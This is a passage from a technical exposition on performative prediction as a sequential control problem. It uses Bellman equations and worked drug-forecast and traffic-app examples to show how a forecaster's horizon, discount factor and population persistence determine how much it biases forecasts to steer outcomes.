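If the population is large, the current distribution and the deployed model together determine the next distribution, even though each patient's recovery is uncertain. There is only one possible next state, so the general Bellman equation's average over next states is unnecessary.

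Starting from a population d, the firm minimizes

Σ γᵗ c(dₜ, θₜ), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

Call the lowest achievable total V(d, H). The first model affects the first term directly, and it affects the later terms only by determining d₁. At d₁ the firm faces the same problem with one round fewer, so the best it can do from there is V(d₁, H − 1), multiplied by γ because everything happens one round later. Therefore

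V(d, H) = min over θ of { c(d, θ) + γV(Tr(d; θ), H − 1) },

with V(d, 0) = 0. With an infinite horizon the number of remaining rounds never changes, and the same function V(d) appears on both sides.

The best fixed model makes sense only for populations that settle. The Bellman equation avoids this restriction because V takes the starting population as an argument. If γ is below 1 and the loss is bounded, the total discounted loss is finite even when the population never settles. The solution is a policy, which can choose a different model for each population.

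In the previous section's population, the share of ones alternates between 30% and 70% regardless of the model. If the firm measures its squared error after each swap, the best fixed forecast is 50%, with an expected loss of 0.25 per round. Retraining always forecasts the previous share, so its expected loss is 0.37. A policy that forecasts 70% when the current share is 30%, and 30% when it is 70%, has an expected loss of 0.21, the lowest possible.

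### Scoring before or after the response

The cost depends on when the firm measures its loss. If it scores a model before the population responds,

c(d, θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from d.

If it scores the model after the response,

c(d, θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from Tr(d; θ).

Tsoy and colleagues call the first case, such as the traffic app, rapid deployment and the second, such as the drug estimate, slow deployment. Brown and colleagues score a decision after the population responds to it. In *Online Performative Decision Making with Latent Distribution States* (Chen and Hanasusanto, 2026), a decision maker instead samples the current population, chooses an action and measures the reward on that population before it changes.

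The state and the transition are the same under both conventions, but the one-step problems differ. With H = 1 and scoring before the response, the best model is simply the best fit to the current population, which is what retraining produces. With H = 1 and scoring after the response, the firm already has a reason to move the population. The split into learning and steering by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with the current population d in place of D(φ), makes this visible. Under scoring after the response, the quantity that the firm minimizes at each step is

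Risk(θ, d) + [Risk(θ, Tr(d; θ)) − Risk(θ, d)] + γV(Tr(d; θ)).

The first term is the learning part and the bracket is the steering part. The last term, the continuation term, is absent from one-step risk. It penalizes the firm according to the loss that even the best later models would incur on the resulting population. Scoring the model before the population responds removes the bracket but keeps the continuation term.

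This is a motive for control because a firm can lower the continuation term without making its present forecast any more accurate. Consider a forecast q of a cure rate r, scored by squared error before patients respond. Let r′ be the next cure rate, and let k be the change in r′ per unit change in q. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

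q = r − ½γkV′(r′),

where V′ is the slope of V. The forecast departs from the true rate by an amount proportional to the discount factor, the influence on the next state, and the sensitivity of later losses to that state. If any of these is zero, the best forecast is accurate.

For the drug without memory, r′ = 0.6 + 0.2q, so k = 0.2. Suppose the current rate is 75%, two rounds remain, and γ = 0.9. In the last round there are no later losses to influence, so the company announces the true rate and loses r′(1 − r′). The formula then gives a first forecast of 79.7%.

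| First forecast | Loss in round 1 | Cure rate in round 2 | Loss in round 2 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.1875 | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.3563 |
| 79.7% | 0.1897 | 75.9% | 0.1827 | 0.3541 |

The company accepts a larger error in the first round because it raises the cure rate and makes the second round's patients easier to predict. Tsoy and colleagues prove this pattern for their general linear model. When they score forecasts before the population responds, a one-round forecaster is unbiased, while a two-round forecaster generally biases its first forecast and leaves its last one accurate.

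### Populations without memory

If the population has no memory, then Tr(d; θ) = D(θ) for every d. Under scoring after the response, the cost in round t is the loss of θₜ on D(θₜ), which is the performative risk PR(θₜ). The objective becomes

PR(θ₀) + γPR(θ₁) + γ²PR(θ₂) + …

Each model appears in exactly one term of the sum, so the firm can minimize each term separately. The performative optimum is therefore the best choice in every round, for any horizon and any discount factor. The Bellman equation gives the same result, because V is the same for every population and so cannot affect the choice of model. The drug company announces 83.3% whether it plans for one round or a thousand, and it still exaggerates only for the one-step reason.

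This proof assumes that the firm knows the distribution map. A firm that does not know it may use early rounds to experiment, which connects the rounds again because the results guide later choices. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore describe the memoryless case as closer to a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs are unknown and do not depend on earlier choices.

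Scoring before the response changes the result, even though the population still has no memory. In round t, the firm now scores θₜ on D(θₜ₋₁), the population that the previous model produced. Its cost is Risk(θₜ, D(θₜ₋₁)), which Perdomo and colleagues call the decoupled performative risk. Every model except the last now affects two terms, its own loss and the loss of its successor. The last deployed model is therefore a state. Writing φ for it,

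V(φ) = min over θ of { Risk(θ, D(φ)) + γV(θ) }.

With γ = 0, this equation describes repeated retraining, so retraining is the myopic policy for this decision problem. A stable model is a point where the myopic policy stops changing the model.

A patient firm generally comes to rest somewhere else. Suppose the risk is smooth and the firm settles on a model θ inside the allowed range. A small change to the model in one round changes that round's loss through the fit, and it changes the next round's loss, discounted by γ, through the distribution. If θ is optimal, the two effects cancel:

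(effect through the fit) + γ × (effect through the distribution) = 0.

At γ = 0, this is the condition for a stable model. As γ approaches 1, the left side approaches the derivative of PR(θ), so the condition becomes the one the performative optimum satisfies. For the drug, the resting forecast is 75% at γ = 0, 78.6% at γ = 0.5 and 82.3% at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 83.3% as γ approaches 1. So in this example, a frequently updated forecaster with γ close to 1 eventually settles near the forecast that a forecaster scored after the response would make from the start.

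### Replacing the population with a few numbers

The Bellman equation is hard to solve because V has to assign a number to every possible population. Even if people fall into only ten categories and the firm rounds each category's share to a whole percentage point, there are about 4.3 trillion possible populations. If people also differ in a continuous feature such as income, the state has infinitely many dimensions. Researchers in mean-field control, who also treat distributions as states, have developed dynamic programming for such problems. Chen and Hanasusanto still consider it difficult to learn how whole distributions change, and to plan over them, without further structure.

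They replace the distribution with a finite statistic,

x(d) = E[ψ(z)], with z drawn from d,

where ψ converts each person's record into a fixed list of numbers. The statistic is the list of population averages. In terms of costs, it has to satisfy two conditions:

- Two populations with the same statistic must give the same expected cost for every model.
- Two populations with the same statistic must have the same next statistic after the firm deploys the same model.

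The statistic does not have to determine the whole next distribution. If both conditions hold, the firm can plan with

V(x) = min over θ of { c(x, θ) + γV(T(x, θ)) },

where T gives the next statistic. Chen and Hanasusanto use an equivalent recursion that maximizes an undiscounted reward over a finite horizon.

In the drug example, one number is enough because the expected squared error and the next cure rate both depend on the population only through the current cure rate. Chen and Hanasusanto point out that if the reward or loss is a polynomial in the data, the averages of the relevant powers and products satisfy the first condition. For a linear forecast based on ten features and scored by squared error, these are the averages of the features, the outcome, and their squares and pairwise products, 77 numbers in all. Logistic loss is not a polynomial, and no finite list of averages is enough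 for every model and every population. The firm must then either restrict the populations it considers, for example to a family of distributions with a few parameters, or accept an approximation.

The second condition depends on how the population remembers. Under geometric decay it holds for any choice of ψ, because an average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages:

x(Tr(d; θ)) = βx(d) + (1 − β)x(D(θ)).

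When groups respond with different delays, the firm may need to record more than the averages that determine its loss. Suppose half of the patients react to the current drug forecast and the other half react one round later. An overall cure rate of 70% could mean 80% in the fast group and 60% in the slow group, or 70% in both. If the next forecast leads to a cure rate of 76% in the fast group while the slow group moves to the fast group's previous rate, the overall rate becomes 78% in the first case and 73% in the second. The firm can compute its current loss from the overall rate, but it needs each group's rate to predict the next state.

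Chen and Hanasusanto suggest link flows, speeds and congestion levels as a statistic for traffic, because the same toll can have different effects under different congestion patterns. Their two conditions are assumptions about the population, and a good fit to the current data is not evidence for the second. A more relevant check is to add another average to the statistic and see if predictions of the next round improve. If they do, the firm had left out part of the state.

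### Planning from samples

Even when a finite statistic describes the state, the decision maker may still have to estimate it. In Chen and Hanasusanto's setup, the decision maker draws n people from the current population before choosing an action and estimates x(d) by the sample average. The error is proportional to 1/√n. At a true cure rate of 75%, the estimate has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points with 100 patients and 0.43 points with 10,000. With 100 patients, the company could easily mistake a population at 75% for one at 79%, even though the best forecasts for the two differ.

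Tsoy and colleagues classify their sequential forecasting problem as a partially observed Markov decision problem, meaning that the state is hidden. The best decision can depend on everything the firm has seen, since old observations carry information about the current state. Suppose β = 0.8, the firm knows the transition exactly, and it samples 100 patients per round while the cure rate is near 75%. Today's sample alone estimates the current rate with a standard error of 4.3 points. Last round's sample, projected forward, has a standard error of 0.8 × 4.3 = 3.5 points, because the transition shrinks old errors. Combining the two reduces the standard error to 2.7 points. Chen and Hanasusanto estimate each state from the current sample alone, which is simpler and does not require a known transition.

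A forecaster with only partial observation still has a motive to steer, but the benefit is less certain. In the two-round drug example, the company exaggerates by 4.7 points, which is about the standard error of a sample of 100.

### Whether retraining is enough

Researchers who study retraining agree that performative prediction fits the framework of sequential decisions, but doubt that treating it this way is useful. Perdomo and colleagues say that any instance can become a reinforcement learning problem, where the task is to learn a good policy from experience, but that this loses the structure that makes the instance tractable. Brown and colleagues aim to show when retraining works without the "full strength and complexity" of reinforcement learning. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that tailored algorithms are more efficient even for populations with memory, because a firm sees samples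 from the population as well as its own loss. In *SPRINT-SVRG*, a paper on a faster retraining method, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish the problems by their objectives, saying that performative prediction looks for an equilibrium between a model and its data, while optimal control minimizes cumulative cost as a state changes.

Chen and Hanasusanto make the same distinction but focus on control rather than equilibrium. They observe that work on populations with memory has aimed at equilibrium under retraining, whereas many organizations need to control a single evolving population over a limited period. A method that reliably finds a stable pair does not solve this control problem.

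The efficiency argument is a good reason to use all the available data, but it has no bearing on whether the firm should count later losses. If a firm can sample the current population and knows its loss function, it can calculate how every model would perform on that population without deploying any of them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this performative feedback, and an algorithm that records only the deployed model's loss wastes it. A planner can use the same samples, as Chen and Hanasusanto do when they estimate the state.

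Some of the disagreement also comes from confusing a decision problem with a method for solving it. If the firm knows the transition map, it can solve the Bellman equation by dynamic programming, without reinforcement learning. If it doesn't, it has to learn how the population responds, but general-purpose reinforcement learning is only one way to do that. Perdomo and colleagues show that the translation also works in reverse. If θ is a whole policy and a single case z is the entire sequence of states and actions that follows, reinforcement learning becomes a performative prediction problem without memory. Problems in either framework can therefore be written in the other, and the practical difference is which objective the researchers choose.

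For populations with memory, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a decision problem whose reward is the performative risk PR(θ). Since PR(θ) is a loss, the reward should be its negative. More importantly, PR(θ) depends only on the model. If it were the cost, the objective would be the sum from the memoryless proof, and the transition map would not affect the best decision. With memory, the cost must also depend on the current population d, because the model is scored on the population Tr(d; θ).

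Suppose the drug's cure rate is 60%, β = 0.8, and the company announces 83.3%. The performative risk is 0.183, but the rate rises only to 63.3% in the first round, so the loss in that round is 0.272. A planner that used the performative risk would overlook this extra loss during the transition, which is the reason the nine-round company should stay at 75%.

Brown and colleagues bound the distance between a stable model and the best fixed model. Neither is generally the discounted optimum, so a firm with a long horizon can't tell from this bound alone whether retraining is good enough. The extra loss from retraining can be small. In the two-round drug example, a company that retrains keeps forecasting 75%, and its loss is 0.6% higher than the optimum. If the cure rate is instead 0.3 + 0.6q, the company still forecasts 75%, but the best first forecast is 95%, and the loss from retraining is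 about 8% higher than the optimum.

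## A forecaster whose optimal behaviour can be solved exactly

The previous section's drug company exaggerated its first forecast by almost five percentage points, even though it had only one later round to consider and the population forgot old forecasts at once. With more rounds and more memory, a planner usually has to solve the Bellman equation on a computer. Tsoy and colleagues study a case simple enough to solve with algebra, in which each outcome is yes or no and the population responds linearly to forecasts.

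### The model

Count a yes as ½ and a no as −½. If the average outcome is p, the frequency of yes is ½ + p, so p = 0.2 means 70%. Forecasts use the same scale, from θ = −½ (0%) to θ = ½ (100%). After the forecast in round t, the population moves to

p(t+1) = αθ(t) + βp(t) + (1 − |α| − β)π.

Here π is the natural level, where the population would settle if nobody responded to forecasts. A share |α| of the next state comes from the forecast, a share β carries over from the current state, and the remaining 1 − |α| − β pulls the population back towards π. If α is negative, forecasts are self-defeating, as in the traffic example.

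The main example in this section has α = 0.3, β = 0.56 and π = 0.2, and starts at p(0) = 0.2. It could describe a drug that naturally cures 70% of patients, whose beliefs about it change slowly. The company can make every forecast exactly right by announcing 70% every round, because the cure rate then stays at 70%.

### How squared error rewards certainty

Let z be one patient's outcome, either ½ or −½. Its average is p, and its square is always ¼. The expected squared error of a forecast θ is therefore

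θ² − 2θp + ¼ = (θ − p)² + (¼ − p²).

This is the same split into error and remaining uncertainty as in the first drug example, since ¼ − p² equals r(1 − r) when r = ½ + p. A company whose forecasts move p can reduce the remaining uncertainty by pushing the frequency towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.

The two terms grow at different rates. The penalty for exaggerating rises with the square of the error, so small exaggerations add little. One point of error adds 0.0001 and ten points add 0.01. The benefit of moving the frequency increases with its distance from 50%. Raising it from 50% to 51% removes 0.0001 of uncertainty, while raising it from 90% to 91% removes 0.0081. Some exaggeration is therefore nearly always worthwhile, and each shift away from 50% increases the benefit of the next.

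### One round

Suppose the company makes one forecast and measures its loss after patients have responded. The cure rate will be given by p(1) = 0.3θ + 0.14, so the expected loss is

θ² − 2θ(0.3θ + 0.14) + 0.25 = 0.4θ² − 0.28θ + 0.25.

The loss is lowest, at 0.201, when θ = 0.35. The company then announces 85%, and the drug cures 74.5%. An announcement of 70% would have been correct, but its loss would have been higher, at 0.210.

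Tsoy and colleagues describe such results with two measures. The bias is the forecast minus the frequency that the company is judged on, here 85 − 74.5 = 10.5 percentage points. The mean shift is the resulting frequency minus the frequency that would have occurred if nobody had responded, here 74.5 − 70 = 4.5 points. A forecast can have a large bias and a small mean shift. Bias harms people who rely on the forecast by misleading them, while a mean shift can harm the patients by changing what happens to them.

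For other values, write s for the state that the population would reach without any response. It is a weighted average of p(0) and π, and in the example it equals 0.2 because both do. The best forecast is

θ = (1 − |α|)s / (1 − 2α),

cut off at −½ or ½ if it falls outside that range, and provided that α is below ½. With α = 0.3, the company multiplies the natural distance from 50% by 1.75.

When the drug is weak, the same formula gives a forecast that lowers the cure rate. If the natural cure rate is 30%, the company announces 15% and the rate falls to 25.5%. This improves the company's score because expected squared error is lower when outcomes are more predictable, whether patients recover or stay ill.

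If the company instead measures its loss before patients respond, its single forecast is an unbiased 70%.

### Two rounds

Now let the company forecast twice with γ = 0.9, still measuring each loss before the response. Its last forecast is again accurate and leaves only the uncertainty ¼ − p(1)², so the first forecast minimizes

(θ − 0.2)² − 0.9(0.3θ + 0.14)²,

after dropping constants. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = 0.2378/0.919 = 0.259, or 75.9%. The cure rate rises to 71.8%, which the company then announces. The exaggeration lowers the discounted total loss from 0.399 to 0.396, less than 1%.

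Measuring the losses after the response makes the company much bolder.

| Two-round company | First forecast | Cure rate after it | Second forecast | Cure rate after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Measures loss before the response | 75.9% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| Measures loss after the response | 100% | 79.0% | 97.6% | 83.3% |

In the last row, the company starts by announcing that the drug always works. Its loss in that round is 0.210, the same as an accurate forecast would have given, because the drop in uncertainty offsets the error of 21 points. The benefit comes in the second round, when the higher cure rate has partly carried over and the loss falls to 0.159. With only one round, the company would have announced 85%.

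### No last round

A company that goes on forecasting indefinitely never reaches an accurate final forecast. To find where it comes to rest when it measures losses before the response, consider a small increase in the forecast. The immediate cost per unit of increase is 2(θ − p), the slope of the squared error. The benefit comes later. The increase raises the next state by α, the one after that by αβ, then by αβ², and so on. At a constant forecast θ, each unit of increase in p lowers that round's loss by 2θ. The discounted benefit is

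2θ(γα + γ²αβ + γ³αβ² + …) = 2θγα/(1 − γβ).

At rest, cost and benefit are equal, and the population also stays where it is. These two conditions are

θ − p = γαθ/(1 − γβ) and (1 − β)p = αθ + (1 − |α| − β)π.

With γ = 0.3, the solution is a forecast of 80.3% and a cure rate of 77.0%. Although the company is very impatient, giving next round's loss less than a third of the weight of today's, the cure rate is still seven points above the natural one, and the forecast is another three points higher. The company's loss per round falls from 0.210 to 0.178.

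The company approaches this point gradually. The total loss is quadratic in the forecasts and the dynamics are linear, so the best policy is a straight line in the current state as long as the forecasts stay between 0% and 100%:

θ = θ* + K(p − p*), with K = 2/(1 + χ) and χ = √(1 − 4γα(α + β)/(1 − γβ²)),

where θ* and p* are the resting forecast and state. In the example, K is about 1.10. The company first announces 72.5%, and the gap to the resting point then shrinks by about 11% per round, so it halves in six rounds. An observer who saw only the first few rounds would find a forecaster that exaggerates by two or three points and a drug that seems to be getting slightly better.

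Measuring losses after the response starts the benefit one round earlier, so the resting condition becomes θ − p = αθ/(1 − γβ). If the natural frequency is 50%, the corresponding policy is

θ = 2(1 − |α|)s/(1 − 2α + ξ), with ξ = √(1 − 4α(1 − α)/(1 − γβ²)),

again provided that the forecasts stay within the allowed range. In the main example they do not. No discount factor gives a resting point below certainty, not even γ = 0. A company that considers only the current round announces 85%, then 91.3%, then 97.5%, and then 100% in every later round. At each step it makes the best one-round choice for a population that its own earlier forecasts have already moved. The cure rate eventually settles at 90.5%.

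### Certainty, jumps and oscillation

The formulas so far describe a forecaster that shifts its forecasts slightly. Outside certain limits on its influence and patience, the best forecast is instead at or near one end of the scale.

The simplest case is a single forecast whose loss is measured after the population responds. If α is above ½, the reduction in uncertainty outweighs the squared error however large the exaggeration, so the company announces certainty for any population. If α is below ½, the company does so only if the natural frequency is extreme enough. With α = 0.3, the threshold is 78.6%. A company that measures losses before the response can also end up announcing certainty if it plans far enough ahead. In the main example, its long-run forecast reaches 100% once γ exceeds about 0.47.

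When influence is at least ½, the forecast also jumps. Suppose α = 0.6. If the natural cure rate is 51%, the company announces 100% and the drug cures 80.4% of patients. If the natural rate is 49%, it announces 0% and the drug cures 19.6%. A two-point difference in the natural cure rate therefore changes the share of patients cured by about 61 points.

Planning ahead makes such jumps possible at lower influence. For two forecasts measured after the response, Tsoy and colleagues show that the forecast can depend discontinuously on the starting state when

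1 − 2α < √γ |α|β.

In one plotted case, α = 0.45, β = 0.44, γ = 0.5 and the natural frequency is 70%. As the starting frequency rises, a one-round forecaster with this influence would change its forecast continuously, but the two-round forecaster's forecast jumps from 0% to about 90% when the starting frequency passes roughly 43%. Below that point, the two-round forecaster minimises its total loss by pushing the population down, even though the natural frequency is far above 50%. At the jump, the two plans have the same total loss, so an arbitrarily small measurement error can determine which one the company follows.

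A negative α can produce oscillation instead, if the company measures losses before the response and the influence is stronger than the persistence (|α| > β). For example, an app might forecast each day the chance that road A will be less busy than road B. Without the app, each road is the less busy one on half of all days. Drivers forget yesterday's traffic (β = 0) but respond strongly to yesterday's forecast (α = −0.8). With γ = 0.9, the app's best long-run policy is to alternate between announcing 100% and 0%. A forecast of 100% sends so many drivers to road A that its chance is only 10% the next day. The app then announces 0%, which sends drivers to road B and raises road A's chance to 90%.

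The app is right nine days out of ten and has a loss of 0.10 per day. An app that always announced 50% would keep the roads balanced but have a loss of 0.25. Balance gives the worst score because nobody can predict which road will be less busy. A large imbalance is easy to predict even if it changes sides every day.

Persistence prevents this oscillation when β is larger than |α|. Part of today's imbalance then survives the drivers' reaction, and the app does better to preserve it by understating the imbalance, so that fewer drivers switch. Because the weights add up to 1, a β of 0.56 limits |α| to at most 0.44, so the main example would not oscillate even if its α were negative.

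### Comparison with a naive forecaster

Tsoy and colleagues compare the optimal forecaster with a naive one, which announces the current frequency each round, as repeated retraining does.

For the drug at its natural cure rate, the naive forecaster looks better on both measures. It announces 70% with no bias and causes no mean shift, while the optimal forecaster changes the cure rate. But this comparison starts from a population at rest. If the population is moving for other reasons, the naive forecast is out of date by the time patients respond. Suppose a drug with α = 0.3 currently cures 70% of patients but has a natural cure rate of 50%, and the company evaluates a single forecast after patients respond.

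| Persistence | Forecaster | Forecast | Resulting cure rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.56 | Naive | 70% | 67.2% | 2.8 points |
| β = 0.56 | Optimal | 78% | 69.6% | 8.4 points |
| β = 0.14 | Naive | 70% | 58.8% | 11.2 points |
| β = 0.14 | Optimal | 57% | 54.9% | 2.1 points |

When most of the old state carries over, the naive forecast is nearly right and the optimal forecaster exaggerates heavily. When the population changes quickly, the optimal forecaster exaggerates only a little and avoids the much larger error of describing patients as they used to be.

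The ranking on mean shift also changes when forecasts are self-defeating. In the two-road example, with α = −0.3 and β = 0.56, suppose that road A would naturally be less busy on 70% of days. A naive app announces 70%, drivers respond, and the frequency falls to 58%, giving a bias of 12 points and a mean shift of −12. Its loss after the response is 0.258, worse than the 0.25 it would get by announcing 50% with no information about the roads. If the app instead minimises its loss after the response, it announces 58.8% and the frequency falls only to 61.4%, giving a bias of −2.6 points and a mean shift of −8.6.

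Over a long period the naive app becomes accurate, as its forecast and the frequency both settle at 53.8%. An app that measures losses before the response and plans with γ = 0.9 settles at a forecast of 52.9% and a frequency of 54.4%. It gives up some accuracy to keep the roads slightly less balanced, so the naive app still moves drivers more. The difference between the apps is small compared with the fall from 70% that both cause.

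In their summary for a general audience, Tsoy and colleagues say that training methods that account for performativity often cause more bias and a larger shift than standard ones. Their formulas support this for a self-fulfilling forecast of a population at rest, but for self-defeating forecasts measured after the response, they show that these methods cause a smaller initial bias and a smaller shift than the naive method.

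### Consequences for drugs and roads

The factor by which a company exaggerates depends on its influence, so a patient who compares announcements may choose the worse drug. If every company exaggerated by the same factor, the ranking would survive and the patient would suffer little harm. Suppose drug A naturally cures 70% of patients and has α = 0.3, while drug B naturally cures 75% and has α = 0.1. Under one-round scoring after the response, drug A's company announces 85% and drug B's company announces 78.1%. With the placebo effect included, drug A cures 74.5% and drug B cures 75.3%. Drug B is better with or without the placebo effect, but anyone who compares the announcements would choose drug A. Tsoy and colleagues warn that bias could hide the most effective drug, and this is one way it could happen.

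They judge the traffic app by the same two measures. Its bias sends some drivers to the worse road, which is probably undesirable. Its mean shift can be helpful, because traffic is more evenly divided than it would be without any response. This happens whenever the app measures losses after the response, and also when it measures them before the response but has little influence. If the app has a large influence, measuring before the response causes the daily swings between roads described above.

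### When the response is unknown

So far, the optimal forecaster has known α, β, π and the current state. Tsoy and colleagues first drop the assumption that it knows the current state. The company sees only a sample of patients before making a single forecast, which it checks after the population has responded. It estimates the cure rate from the sample and puts the estimate into the one-round formula.

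The formula multiplies the estimate's distance from 50% by 1.75, so it also multiplies the sampling error by 1.75. With a sample of 100 patients from the main example, the company's expected loss is about 0.203, compared with 0.201 if it knew the cure rate exactly. A naive company with the same sample has an expected loss of about 0.211. Sampling error therefore removes only a small part of the gain from steering.

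It matters much more in the regime where forecasts jump. In the drug example with α = 0.6 and a natural cure rate of 51%, fewer than half the patients are cured in nearly two out of five samples of 100. The company then announces 0% instead of 100%, and the cure rate becomes about 20% instead of 80%. The company's expected loss is almost the same either way, so it has little reason under this score to collect a larger sample.

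In a further simulation, Tsoy and colleagues have the forecaster learn how the population responds. For the first four rounds, it announces either 0% or 100% at random. It then estimates the parameters of the response by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed outcomes most probable, and follows the policy that would be optimal if those estimates were exact. The forecasts and the frequencies then quickly approach the theoretical values for a forecaster with full knowledge.

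The task is easier in the simulation than it would be in practice, because the algorithm is given the correct assumption that the response is linear and has only a few numbers to estimate. Extreme forecasts are efficient experiments because they have large effects on outcomes, but those effects would also make them hard to justify. In the main example, a single announcement that the drug never works would lower the cure rate from 70% to 49%.

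### How far the result carries

Tsoy and colleagues acknowledge that they study only the average of a yes/no outcome and only a linear response. They give two reasons to expect similar behaviour in other settings. Any smooth response is approximately linear over a small enough range, so the results should hold at least qualitatively when influence is weak. The split into error and uncertainty also applies to many other distributions, so a forecaster that minimizes its loss should generally prefer populations with less uncertainty.

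The straight-line argument supports the modest exaggerations better than the extreme regimes. Announcing certainty, jumping between ends of the scale and alternating between them all use forecasts far from the population's natural level, where a straight line is least likely to describe the response. The model also leaves out credibility. Patients keep responding with α = 0.3 even when the company announces 100% in every round and about one patient in ten stays ill. If they began to discount its announcements, α would fall, and the company would have to treat their trust as part of the state, because exaggerating now would hurt it in later rounds.

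The later paper *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) keeps the linear response but drops the single frequency. It studies classifiers that predict yes or no for each person from that person's features, when the chance of each label shifts linearly with the prediction. The loss depends on the prediction and the label separately, rather than only on whether they agree as in ordinary classification, because predicting yes and predicting no can change the outcome by different amounts.

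The yes/no outcome also matters, because the preference for certainty leads to steering only when forecasts can change how uncertain the outcome is. With a yes/no outcome, moving the average always changes the uncertainty, except at exactly 50%. Many numerical outcomes are not like this. Suppose that a published forecast of house prices raises the average price but leaves the spread around it unchanged. The uncertainty term is then constant, so the forecaster cannot reduce it by steering. If a forecast matches the average price that it produces, it has the lowest possible loss after the response. A forecaster that measures its loss before the response can minimise that loss by announcing the current average every round, however patient it is.

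## How horizon, discount factor and persistence set the amount of steering

A forecaster of a yes/no outcome can lower its later losses by making the population more predictable, which is why the drug company exaggerates. In the linear model of the previous section, a single equation relates the amount of exaggeration to the influence α, the persistence β, the discount factor γ and the number of rounds left. Forecasts and frequencies are still distances from 50%, so 0.2 means 70%.

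### Weighing bias now against predictability later

Suppose the company measures its loss before patients respond. As the previous section showed, its forecast then settles at the level where raising it slightly would increase the current loss by as much as it would reduce later losses, after discounting.

The same balance holds in every round of the best plan. Away from the resting point, however, the forecasts differ from round to round, so each later one needs its own term:

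θ(t) − p(t) = Σ γ^k α β^(k−1) θ(t+k), summed over the remaining steps k = 1, 2, …

The left side is the bias. On the right, αβ^(k−1) is the forecast's effect on the cure rate k rounds later. The last round has no later rounds to affect, so the sum is empty and the forecast is accurate. With two rounds left, the sum has one term. In the previous section's main example (α = 0.3, β = 0.56, γ = 0.9), the second forecast is 0.218, so the first has a bias of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.218 = 0.059, which is the 5.9 points by which the two-round company exaggerated.

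The equation treats the later forecasts as fixed, although the company would adjust them after changing the first. If the change to the first forecast is small, these adjustments don't affect the total, because each later forecast already balances its own losses and gains.

The equation applies to forecasts strictly between 0% and 100%. At 100%, the right side can be larger than the left, in which case the company would exaggerate further if forecasts could go above 100%.

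The same equation shows why self-defeating forecasts can either shrink toward 50% or swing from one side of it to the other. If α is negative and the forecasts stay on one side of 50%, the equation's right side has the opposite sign to the forecast, so the company understates how far the frequency is from 50%. If the forecasts alternate between the two sides of 50%, αθ(t+1) has the same sign as θ(t), so the company overstates that distance, as the two-road app does when it alternates between 100% and 0%.

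### Discounted influence

When the forecast has settled at a constant θ, the equation reduces to the previous section's resting condition,

θ − p = Mθ, with M = γα/(1 − γβ).

The forecast is then θ = p/(1 − M), where M, the discounted influence, is the discounted sum of one forecast's effects on the outcomes used to judge later forecasts. Tsoy and colleagues do not define M, but it comes from rearranging their theorems on the long-run forecast. At M = 0.27, for example, the company multiplies the cure rate's distance from 50% by 1/0.73, or about 1.37.

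If the company measures its loss after patients respond, every effect counts one round earlier, and the discounted influence is

M = α/(1 − γβ),

and p stands for the frequency after the response. The following values are for α = 0.3.

| γ | Before response, β = 0 | Before response, β = 0.56 | After response, β = 0 | After response, β = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
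| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| close to 1 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

A company with γ = 0 has no reason to steer if it measures losses before the population responds, but M is still 0.30 if it measures them after. Without persistence, M measured after the response is the same at every γ, because each forecast affects only its own round. The two ways of measuring losses give converging values of M as γ approaches 1, because delaying a loss by one round then barely changes its discounted value.

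Patience and persistence reinforce each other. At γ = 0.3, raising β from 0 to 0.56 adds only 0.02 to M before the response, because an impatient company gives little weight to later effects. At γ = 0.9, the same change doubles M.

M also determines how much the company gains by steering. Suppose the cure rate is at its natural level π, the company announces π in every later round, and it biases only the current forecast by x. Measured before the response, this changes its total discounted loss by

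x² − 2Mπx.

The best bias is x = Mπ, which lowers the total loss by M²π². Halving M therefore halves the bias but cuts the gain to a quarter. With π = 0.2 and M = 0.54, the best bias is about 11 points and the gain is 0.012. With M = 0.1, the bias is 2 points and the gain is 0.0004, which a company might reasonably decide is too small to pursue.

### Two effects of persistence

The table makes persistence look like a reason to steer more, but this depends on what stays constant when β changes. With α fixed at 0.3, a more persistent population has the same immediate response and remembers it for longer. Its eventual response to a constant forecast is therefore larger. This long-run influence is

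A = α/(1 − β),

which rises from 0.30 at β = 0 to 0.68 at β = 0.56.

The drug in the first sections is different. Its cure rate eventually moves by 0.2 per unit of forecast, however slowly patients change their beliefs, so A is fixed at 0.2 and higher persistence lowers α. For losses measured before the response, M can be rewritten as

M = A × γ(1 − β) / [γ(1 − β) + (1 − γ)].

The fraction compares the share of the old state that the population loses per round, 1 − β, with the company's impatience, 1 − γ. For a given A, more persistence now reduces steering, because more of the effect arrives in later rounds, which the company discounts more heavily. At γ = 0.9, M falls from 0.18 at β = 0 to 0.13 at β = 0.8 and 0.06 at β = 0.95. The forecast the company eventually settles on falls from 82.3% to 79.8% and 77.1%. The best fixed forecast is 83.3% in all three cases.

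Persistence in the population increases steering if each forecast's immediate effect is held fixed. If instead the eventual effect is held fixed and persistence only delays it, persistence reduces steering, but only slightly when the forecaster is very patient.

M reaches half of the long-run influence when γ = 1/(2 − β). For the San Francisco parking block that Ray and colleagues studied, 95.9% of the old state carried over each week, so the halfway point is a weekly γ of 0.96. A planner with that discount factor would count a loss a year away at 12% of its size. Most public bodies are presumably more patient, so even a population that takes two years to settle could be worth steering if its long-run response were large enough.

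### How the horizon matters

A limited horizon removes the later terms of the sum. If the forecast is constant, the first n terms make up a fraction 1 − (γβ)^n of M. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.56, γβ is about 0.5, so each round adds about half as much as the one before, and the first five rounds contribute 97% of M.

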